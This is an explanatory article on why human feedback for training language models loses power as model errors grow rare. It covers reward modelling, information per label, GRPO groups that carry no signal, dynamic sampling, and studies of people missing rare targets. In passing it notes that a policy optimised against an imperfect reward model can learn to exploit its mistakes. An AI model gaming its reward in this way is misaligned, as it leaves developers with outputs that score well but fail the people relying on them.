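# How human feedback weakens when AI errors become rare

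## How human judgements train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or grade the outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until the second model scores its outputs highly. The method became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is still a standard stage in building a language model.

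RLHF needs bad outputs to compare with good ones, and people who can tell them apart. As a system improves, it produces fewer bad outputs, and people who seldom see them tend to overlook a larger share of those that remain.

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that produces outputs from prompts. A *rater* is a person who judges outputs to supply training data. A *reviewer* approves or rejects an AI system's work in actual use, as an editor might with a drafted article. The reviewer's decisions may or may not be used for training.

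### One judgement, from rater to policy

Developers start with a language model that can continue a text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then train it further using raters' judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives three reasons for this second step: good examples are expensive, many qualities have no single correct answer to imitate, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

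Suppose a customer asks for the total of a $240 invoice after a 15% discount, and the policy produces two outputs. Output A gives the correct total, $204. Output B gives $225 because it subtracts $15 instead of 15%. A rater picks A, and the developer records three things: the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected one. The record does not include the rater's reason, and often does not include how strongly the rater preferred A. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point preference scale, whose ratings the developers reduced to which output was preferred before using them for training.

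Developers next train a *reward model*, which learns from raters' judgements to score outputs in their place. They usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the last layer with one that produces a single number, and they fit it to a large collection of records like the one about the invoice. The policy then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. No person needs to read these outputs, and the rater's one verdict on discounts affects them only through the scores.

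In the formulation of Liu and colleagues, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an approximation, and a policy optimised without restraint can exploit its weaknesses. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but they need the same labels.

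Developers then repeat the cycle. According to Lambert, teams want labels on outputs from the current model or closely related ones, since models write differently and old comparisons fit a new model less well. Meta collected such data in 14 stages for Llama 2. Raters therefore see fewer errors as the model improves.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Nobody can observe the "true" reward of an output. Developers have only verdicts, so they need an assumption that connects verdicts to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

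P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. As A pulls ahead, the probability climbs towards 1. To fit the reward model, developers minimise a loss that is small when the model expected the rater's choice and large when it did not:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the correct invoice total (A) a score of 1.5 and the wrong one (B) a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 0.73 probability that a rater prefers A. If the rater does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores. At a difference of 2, the probability would be 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the rater carelessly picked B instead, the loss on the original scores would be −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training would push the scores the wrong way, because the formula treats a careless mistake the same as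 a real preference.

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result as any other pair one point apart. The scale therefore has no zero point that separates correct outputs from wrong ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences and the resulting model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

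Lambert points out that a rater picks the better output in a pair even when both are right or both are wrong, so "chosen" does not mean "correct". If both invoice answers gave $204, a rater might choose the one with the tidier layout, and the record would have the same form as if the rater had caught an error.

Raters can also judge outputs one at a time, approving or rejecting each. The reward model then estimates the probability p that an output is acceptable, with a loss of −ln p if the rater approved it and −ln(1 − p) if the rater rejected it. Lambert calls models of this sort, fitted to labels of right and wrong, outcome reward models. They don't need pairs, but they still need both approvals and rejections, because a model trained only on approvals could bring its loss close to zero by giving every output a probability close to 1.

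All of this assumes that the verdict reflects what the rater thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer without a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept, though, that the assumption is safer when one output is clearly better than the other, as is the case with errors like the invoice one. From here on, a "wrong" output means one that a competent person with enough time would reject, which excludes matters of taste.

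### Where the labels come from

Much of the labelling is paid, and a good deal of it is now skilled work. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Specialists can earn far more. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe lawyers, medical doctors and people with PhDs grading AI models' answers.

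Ordinary users also supply labels when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its training data may include material from users' feedback and bug reports.

Generative systems produce work far faster than people can check it, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues note in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), and this pushes organisations towards using one AI system to judge another. AI judges are also cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. An AI judge may pick the better of two outputs or grade one output against a rubric, a checklist written for that prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. The leading laboratories still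 regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

For some tasks, a program can judge the output. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or check that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g when the prompt asks for that. Boredom can make human judges less reliable but doesn't affect these checks. When the policy rarely fails, though, the checks still find few failures to train on.

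The source of the judgements affects what the reward model can learn. The model cannot learn a distinction that its labellers never make, so it cannot learn to penalise an error that they always overlook.

### What a rater can get right and wrong

Suppose a company's policy produces 10,000 outputs a week, and one rater approves or rejects each. The *error rate* is the true share of outputs that are wrong. It is 20% early in training, or 2,000 wrong outputs a week, and 1% late in training, or 100 a week.

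Each decision falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for an early week, assuming raters reject 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones.

| | Rater rejects | Rater approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** (2,000) | Hit: 1,600 | Miss: 400 |
| **Output is correct** (8,000) | False alarm: 400 | Correct approval: 7,600 |

The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that raters reject, here 1,600 out of 2,000. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that they reject, here 400 out of 8,000. The raters reject 2,000 outputs in all, which equals the number of errors only because they accept 400 wrong outputs and reject 400 correct ones. The share of outputs that raters reject is generally a poor guide to the error rate.

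Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a rater catches errors, and it becomes less informative as errors become rare. In a late week, when only 1% of outputs contain errors, a rater who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time and catch no errors.

A rater may miss an error because it looks just like a correct answer, or because it looks a little suspicious but not enough for the rater to reject it. The hit rate doesn't distinguish between these two reasons. Psychologists who study how people watch for rare events have long used signal detection theory to separate them. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) sets out a version in which every item gives the observer some amount of evidence. Wrong outputs give more evidence of error than correct ones on average, but the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two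 averages, so it measures how well a rater can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence a rater requires before rejecting an output.

Both quantities can be worked out from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.65. The early raters therefore have a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a criterion of about 0.4. Raters with a higher criterion are more inclined to approve.

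If the criterion rises to 1.0 and sensitivity stays the same, the hit rate drops from 80% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.3%. The raters can tell good work from bad as well as before, but they want more proof before they object. A loss of sensitivity, by contrast, tends to lower hits and raise false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that if false alarms are already close to zero, they can't fall much further, so it becomes hard to know which of the two changes has happened. This may well be the case for raters of a very good policy, who reject almost nothing.

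The distinction also shows up in experiments on AI overseers. Chen and colleagues had five language models check recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how detailed an account of the work came with each one. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But in the most susceptible overseer, false alarms on correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the account became more detailed. Judged by its hit rate alone, it would have seemed an excellent checker. The errors were always visible in the evidence the overseers were shown, so the near-perfect hit rate probably does not carry over to errors that take work to find.

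### Two different losses

In an early week, the invented company's raters catch 1,600 errors. In a late week, there are only 100 to catch. At their earlier hit rate of 80%, the raters would catch 80 of them. If that rate has fallen to 60%, they catch 60 and approve the other 40.

The drop from 1,600 to 80 comes entirely from the policy's improvement, which leaves fewer failures to learn from however careful the raters are. The drop from 80 to 60 comes from the raters noticing a smaller share of the failures they review. On these made-up numbers, scarcity accounts for most of the decline, and the company would need about 27 late weeks to collect as many caught errors as it once got in one. Missed errors also do a kind of harm that scarcity doesn't, because an error that a rater approves enters the data as an example of good work.

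The two losses also need different remedies. Generating extra failures does not make raters more attentive, and more attentive raters would still have only 100 errors a week to find.

The shortage of failures doesn't matter much for a policy that will only ever suggest films. One poor suggestion in a hundred does little harm, and the shortage mostly means that training has succeeded. It matters more when the remaining errors are serious. If the 10,000 weekly outputs were drug doses, a 1% error rate would mean 5,200 wrong doses a year, and raters who caught 60% of them would miss 2,080. The shortage also matters when the developer intends to give the policy harder work later. The error rate may well rise again on unfamiliar tasks, when the reward model has had few recent failures to learn from and the raters have spent months approving nearly everything they read.

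## How little each label teaches once failures are rare

Suppose the invented company finds a perfect rater, who rejects every wrong output and approves every correct one. Each label still provides much less information at a 1% error rate than it did at 20%.

### The information in one verdict

Information theory measures a message by how surprising it is. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits. In an early week, a rejection has a probability of 20% and carries 2.3 bits, while an approval carries 0.3. If p is the share of correct outputs, the average over both verdicts is

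H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 0.72 bits per label when 20% of outputs are wrong and 0.08 bits when 1% are. At 10,000 labels a week, the total falls from about 7,200 bits to about 800. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* applies the same limit to reinforcement learning, where a right-or-wrong signal can't carry more information than there was uncertainty about the outcome.

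A late rejection provides more information than an early one, 6.6 bits, because it is more surprising, but there are only 100 late rejections. The 9,900 approvals take up nearly all of the rater's time, yet contribute about 18% of the week's information.

These figures are upper limits, and one bit about something important can matter as much as many bits about something trivial. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on language models has worked far better than such counts would suggest. So the ninefold drop does not mean that training will take nine times as long.

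The loss of feedback is worst for uncommon kinds of error. Suppose one error in a hundred involves a misread currency. The rater sees about 20 of these in an early week but averages about one in a late week, and 37% of late weeks contain none.

### When both outputs are right

If the company collects comparisons instead, its 10,000 outputs make 5,000 pairs. The chance that a random pair contains exactly one wrong output is 2p(1 − p), which falls from 32% to 2%.

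| Pairs per week | Early (20% wrong) | Late (1% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | 1,600 | 99 |
| Both right | 3,200 | 4,900 |
| Both wrong | 200 | 0 or 1 |

The rater still has to pick a winner in the 4,900 pairs with two correct outputs. Each choice can provide up to one bit of information, but only about length, tone or layout. In a late week, the reward model is therefore trained almost entirely to predict raters' taste.

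That may be harmless, or even useful, if the taste is a good one. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to distinguish between correct answers. They trained two small language models on maths problems that each had solved in eight out of eight attempts, using a second reward alongside the one for correctness. For the larger model, rewarding correctness alone gave an average score of 38.7 across eight benchmarks. Adding a reward model's score raised this to 40.2, but adding a reward for varied reasoning lowered it to 35.1, slightly below the 35.8 the model scored before this training. A reward for sound reasoning helped the smaller model but not the larger one.

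A secondary preference can also gradually come to dominate training. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) describes a method that teaches reasoning models to be brief by cutting off unusually long outputs. As more prompts produced only correct outputs, the few truncated outputs came to dominate training. The developers wanted shorter outputs, but a rater's mild preference for long answers could presumably become dominant in the same way without anyone choosing it.

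### Groups with no failure in them

Many developers now train on groups of outputs instead of pairs. The best-known method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. It works as follows:

1. The policy produces a group of outputs, say eight, to the same prompt.
2. A program, a reward model or a rater scores each one. In the simplest case, a correct output gets 1 and a wrong one 0.
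3. The algorithm works out each output's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

With six correct outputs and two wrong ones, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. With seven correct and one wrong, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65. With eight correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the policy. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a model that produces such groups "too correct to learn" in their paper of that name. If the developer uses a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it still applies to these groups, with no reward signal to counteract it.

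The chance that a group of eight outputs contains no failure is p⁸, where p is the success rate. That chance is 17% at a 20% error rate and 92% at 1%. The company's weekly outputs make 1,250 groups. About 1,040 of them contain both right and wrong outputs in an early week, and about 97 do in a late one.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone failure a bigger push, but not enough to make up for its rarity. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, set out the algebra. On average, the correct outputs are a share p of the total and have an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). The wrong ones are a share 1 − p and have an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). Multiply share by size and both sides come to the same weight:

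weight of a prompt = √(p(1 − p))

This is also the standard deviation of a reward that is either 0 or 1. It peaks at 0.50 when the policy fails half the time, and falls from 0.40 at a 20% error rate to 0.10 at 1%.

Groups with no contrast are common in real training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in which 59% of training steps had groups of eight with identical rewards. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late. A group of eight wrong answers also gives no contrast, so not all of this comes from success. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the two cases separately for one small model, with 15% of groups all correct and 25% all wrong.

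He and colleagues also found that the share of such groups in the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 training set-ups. That figure probably overstates the damage, because the set-ups differed in model size and problem difficulty, both of which could affect final accuracy directly.

A reward model, by contrast, gives graded scores, so eight correct outputs seldom get exactly the same one. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) notes that a group's scores can still vary slightly when the policy has effectively nothing left to learn from them. GRPO magnifies these differences because, as Lambert observes, a smaller standard deviation makes the advantages larger. If four outputs score 2.01 and the other four 2.00, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had been right and four wrong. A group of correct outputs may therefore push the policy hard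 towards whatever trivial feature raised the score by 0.01.

### The cost of discarding uninformative groups

One response is to discard these groups and sample more, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call *dynamic sampling* in *DAPO*. They noticed that the share of prompts with only correct outputs kept rising during training, which left fewer prompts to learn from in each batch and made the updates noisier. Their system keeps drawing prompts until it has a full batch of groups that each contain at least one right and one wrong output. When they added this to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, after several other changes, its score on the 2024 AIME went from 42 to 50. The AIME is a hard mathematics exam for American school students.

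With groups of eight, the company would sample about 1.2 groups for each useful one in an early week, when the error rate is 20%, and about 13 groups, or 104 outputs, in a late week, when it is 1%. Sampling one prompt until it has produced both a success and a failure takes almost as many outputs in the late week. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is about 5 at a 20% error rate and 100 at 1%.

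Real systems do this sort of extra sampling. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to turn questions into database queries, draws twelve candidate prompts for every place in a batch and leaves places empty if too few groups qualify. In a test by He and colleagues, where failures were still fairly common, dynamic sampling needed 1.8 times as many outputs as ordinary GRPO.

Yu and colleagues say that the extra sampling barely affected total training time, because the slowest outputs in a batch determine how long generation takes and the model needed fewer training steps. This reasoning applies when a program checks the answers. If people had to read them at $1 per label, which is near the bottom of Lambert's estimates, one useful group would cost about $10 in an early week and more than $100 in a late one.

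The benefit isn't certain either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held back further improvement after accuracy peaked around step 75.

Discarding groups also changes how much the policy trains on each task. According to *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a task's share of the remaining groups is proportional to its share of the prompts multiplied by the fraction of its groups with mixed rewards. Suppose half the company's prompts concern contracts, with a 20% error rate, and half concern invoices, with a 1% error rate. More than 90% of the remaining groups would be about contracts. This is sensible if all errors matter equally, but not if invoice errors cost the company much more.

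Some newer methods try to predict which prompts will give uninformative groups, usually from the prompts' past results, and skip them before generating any outputs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites one that needed 83% fewer outputs than dynamic sampling. But prediction can help only if some prompts fail more often than others.

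### Where the errors are

Very different policies can have the same overall error rate of 1%. If a policy has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one failure. Because failures are equally likely on every prompt, the company can only find more of them by sampling more.

If instead 2% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, random sampling does worse, because only 2% of groups are useful. But once the company identifies the prompts that fail, it can concentrate on them, and 99% of their groups will contain both right and wrong outputs.

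If 1% of prompts fail every time and the rest never fail, GRPO learns nothing from any group, however many the company samples. The policy needs outside help, such as an example of a correct answer. A reward model trained on approvals and rejections could still learn from the 100 wrong outputs, since it compares outputs across prompts.

Kim and colleagues measured how a small reasoning model's errors were distributed across the 7,500 MATH training problems. The model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, attempted each problem 128 times and was right 82.6% of the time. It made no errors on 2,455 of the problems, whereas practically none would have been error-free if all had been equally hard. On another 2,147 it gave between one and seven wrong answers. These two groups make up 61% of the set and are called *saturated prompts*, meaning that the model answers them correctly on nearly every attempt.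 At least nine in ten of the wrong answers must therefore have come from the other 2,898 problems.

Kim and colleagues then trained the model with a variant of GRPO on different sets of problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9 |
| The 2,147 with one to seven failures | 40.7 |
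| The 2,898 unsaturated problems | 41.7 |
| 2,147 problems from a harder set, solved about half the time | 44.0 |

Ordinary training on the nearly saturated problems gained 0.1 points, and on the full set 0.3. Training on the same number of problems with a success rate of about one half gained 3.4. Some of that difference may be due to the content of the harder problems, which belong to another collection. But Kim and colleagues gained much more from the nearly saturated problems by starting new attempts from the opening of a wrong answer.

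Training stalled less in other experiments. Yang and colleagues' larger model improved from 35.8 to 38.7 when trained with plain GRPO on problems it had solved eight times out of eight. A model that fails a problem 10% of the time still has a 43% chance of solving it in all eight attempts, so some failures were probably left to learn from. With plain GRPO, Liang and colleagues' model improved from 82.5% to 86.4% on MATH and from 24.2% to 32.5% on the 2024 AIME. Its starting score on MATH was almost the same as that of Kim and colleagues' model on its training problems.

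Average accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether training will stall. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, while Liang and colleagues turned off their model's "thinking" mode, which may have left room for easy improvements.

### Accurate rewards that barely differ

The trouble is not peculiar to GRPO, or to rewards of 0 and 1. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result about RLHF. They distinguish a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of output pairs that it ranks in the right order, from its *reward variance*, which is how much the reward differs among the policy's own outputs to one prompt:

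reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)²

Suppose one reward model scores the correct invoice answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both are perfectly accurate on this pair because they score the correct answer higher. But the second rewards the policy only 0.01 more for the correct answer, so the training signal is very weak.

The theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. This time is at least proportional to

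(reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies however accurate the reward model is, and it covers the true reward as well as the reward model's estimate of it. In the proof, a low variance makes the slope of the training objective shallow, and also limits how quickly the slope can steepen, so the policy can't soon reach steeper ground.

For the company's 0-or-1 reward, the variance is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.16 to 0.0099. If nothing else in the bound changes, the minimum training time therefore becomes about 2.5 times as long. The real slowdown could be much worse, because this is only a lower limit. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and extremely small training steps, which no developer has.

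Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human labels would have been expensive, so they treated a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that the variances were comparable.

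The sixth model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models, including one that ranked just 66% of the policy's output pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. A measure that combined variance with accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in the true reward, at 0.94.

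Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy learned to exploit their mistakes. A developer therefore needs both properties, and a reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark alone doesn't show whether it will train a policy well.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy. The same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's outputs and nearly identical scores to another's. A reward model that worked well early on may therefore work poorly for training later, though it hasn't changed, because the policy no longer produces the outputs that received low scores.

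Fresh labels can help. In the experiments, the reward model trained entirely on the current policy's outputs had twice the variance of the one trained entirely on outputs from elsewhere. But that policy was weak, and its outputs probably varied a lot in quality. In one of the company's late weeks, 98% of fresh pairs would contain two correct outputs, so new labels would mostly train the reward model to tell good answers apart from each other.

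## Why people miss errors that seldom occur

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers could look at each picture for as long as they liked. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

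Psychologists call the share of items that contain a target its *prevalence*. The *prevalence effect* is the change in people's misses and false alarms when the target becomes rarer or more common. For the invented company's raters, the target is an error, so its prevalence is the error rate.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, even when the number of targets stays the same. Wolfe's team also compared a prevalence of 50% with one of 2%, which is like hiding the same 20 guns and knives among 40 bags or among 1,000. People missed about 20% of them at 50% prevalence and 40% at 2%, Wolfe writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

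People can also miss a particular kind of target because it is rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may have been missed because they were harder to recognise. Still, the company's misread currencies appear in only about 0.01% of outputs late in training, far below 0.15%.

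### Radiologists and airport screeners

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists, who have more reason to care about a missed target than volunteers in a laboratory do. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Half of the added cases showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of all cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers.

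Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single sitting and missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six, so these cancers were visible. The false alarm rate on healthy cases rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the test, although that difference could be due to chance.

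Rarity may not account for the whole gap between the two settings, because radiologists in one of them knew they were being tested, and people who know this may search harder. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder with what they took to be real patients.

Wolfe found a similar pattern when newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags, with threats common only in the fourth (Scientific American, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*). The screeners spotted threats better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. Hiring a lawyer or doctor as a rater may improve the labels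 in other ways, but it probably doesn't remove this problem.

### The rater who makes the fewest mistakes

Some of the effect would occur even if raters never got tired or bored. Suppose a rater has a sensitivity of 2, a little below the 2.5 in the earlier example, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. This rater should reject an output only if it is more likely to be wrong than right.

At a 20% error rate, the odds that an output is correct are 4 to 1 before the rater reads it. To conclude that the output is probably wrong, the rater needs evidence that is more than four times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. At a 1% error rate, the odds are 99 to 1, so the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely. Weak evidence that justified rejecting an output early in training is therefore no longer enough.

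The best criterion also depends on the costs of the two mistakes. If e is the error rate, signal detection theory gives

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − e)/e) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function Φ is the inverse of z. It turns a position on the bell curve into the share of cases below it. A criterion of 0 lies midway between the average correct output and the average wrong one.

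| Error rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

In a late week, the rater who treats both mistakes as equally bad catches about 10 of the 100 errors and wrongly rejects about five correct outputs, for a total of 95 mistakes. If the rater had kept the early criterion, they would still catch 62% of the errors but would also wrongly reject about 450 correct outputs, for a total of nearly 490 mistakes. Letting 90 errors through is therefore right by the rater's own standard, but it is barely better than approving everything unread, which would produce 100 mistakes.

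In the last row, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The rater now catches 84 errors but also rejects about 1,570 correct outputs, so only one rejection in 20 is correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable when the rater is checking drug doses, but not film suggestions.

Part of the prevalence effect is therefore a sensible response to the wrong incentives. A company that pays raters for accuracy, or for agreeing with colleagues who approve nearly everything, in effect tells them that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Evans and colleagues call the effect "probably adaptive" in ordinary life, where it is usually wise to doubt that we have seen something very unlikely, such as a flying saucer.

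Rarity matters much less when errors are obvious. If sensitivity is 4 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal reviewer's hit rate falls only from 95% to 80% as the error rate goes from 20% to 1%. The task in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* appears to have been fairly easy, which may be why the paper reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices.

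Real people don't behave exactly like this ideal rater. The radiologists' clinical results imply a sensitivity of about 1.4. At that sensitivity, someone who only wanted to minimise mistakes would have found fewer than 1% of the cancers. The radiologists found 70%, so they evidently treated a missed cancer as far worse than a false alarm, but they still missed more cancers in the clinic than in the test.

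Rewards and feedback can make people less likely to miss rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, although prevalence had a stronger effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block of images, one group read an invented message that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. This group then missed fewer cancers than people who got no message, but raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not reliably change.

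When the invented messages also covered false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. In another experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses.

### Haste, habit and wandering attention

The experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled mostly fit the idea of a shifting criterion. At low prevalence, people's criterion was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

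But the criterion is calculated only from hits and false alarms, so it rises whenever people answer "nothing there" more often, whatever the cause. They may want more evidence, but they may also have stopped looking or pressed the wrong key.

One well-supported explanation is that people stop searching too early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. A rater might likewise read the first half of a long answer, find nothing wrong, and approve it without reading the rest.

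Slowing raters down may not be enough. Kunar and colleagues note that earlier attempts to make people respond more slowly did little to reduce their tendency to miss rare targets. One reason, Fleck and Mitroff suggest, is that people can wait before they start searching and then search as briefly as before.

Fleck and Mitroff attribute these misses to habit. After pressing the "absent" key hundreds of times, a person may press it again and notice the target a moment too late. They tested this by having 20 people look for tools among other everyday objects, varying how often a tool appeared across three levels. Half of the participants could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next picture.

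| Prevalence | Misses, no corrections possible | Misses, before corrections | Misses, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At the lowest prevalence, people who could correct themselves recovered well over half of the tools they had missed, so they had evidently seen those tools. For the group that could not make corrections, calculated sensitivity was about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence, while the criterion rose from 0.6 to 1.4. These two measures cannot show whether people pressed a key too hastily or demanded more evidence before reporting a tool.

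An undo button is easy to add and might help raters who judge short outputs every few seconds, but it would probably help less with long outputs. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that hasty responses explain radiologists' misses, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while the volunteers in their study took less than three seconds on a picture.

A more recent explanation is that people's minds wander when there is little to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

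People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays with a target, minds wandered more in the group that saw targets less often. Statistical models of misses fitted far better when they included mind wandering, and adding target prevalence to those models hardly improved the fit.

Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the prevalence effect. Even this may be too strong, because their best-fitting model for misses also left out any influence of prevalence on mind wandering. Taken literally, that would mean rarity caused no misses, although the low-prevalence group clearly missed more targets. Mind wandering was associated with more false alarms as well as more misses. This pattern is a sign of lower sensitivity, which Caruso and colleagues did not find across the wider literature. However, the repeated questions may have kept people's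 attention on the task, so the experiment may understate how much their minds would normally wander.

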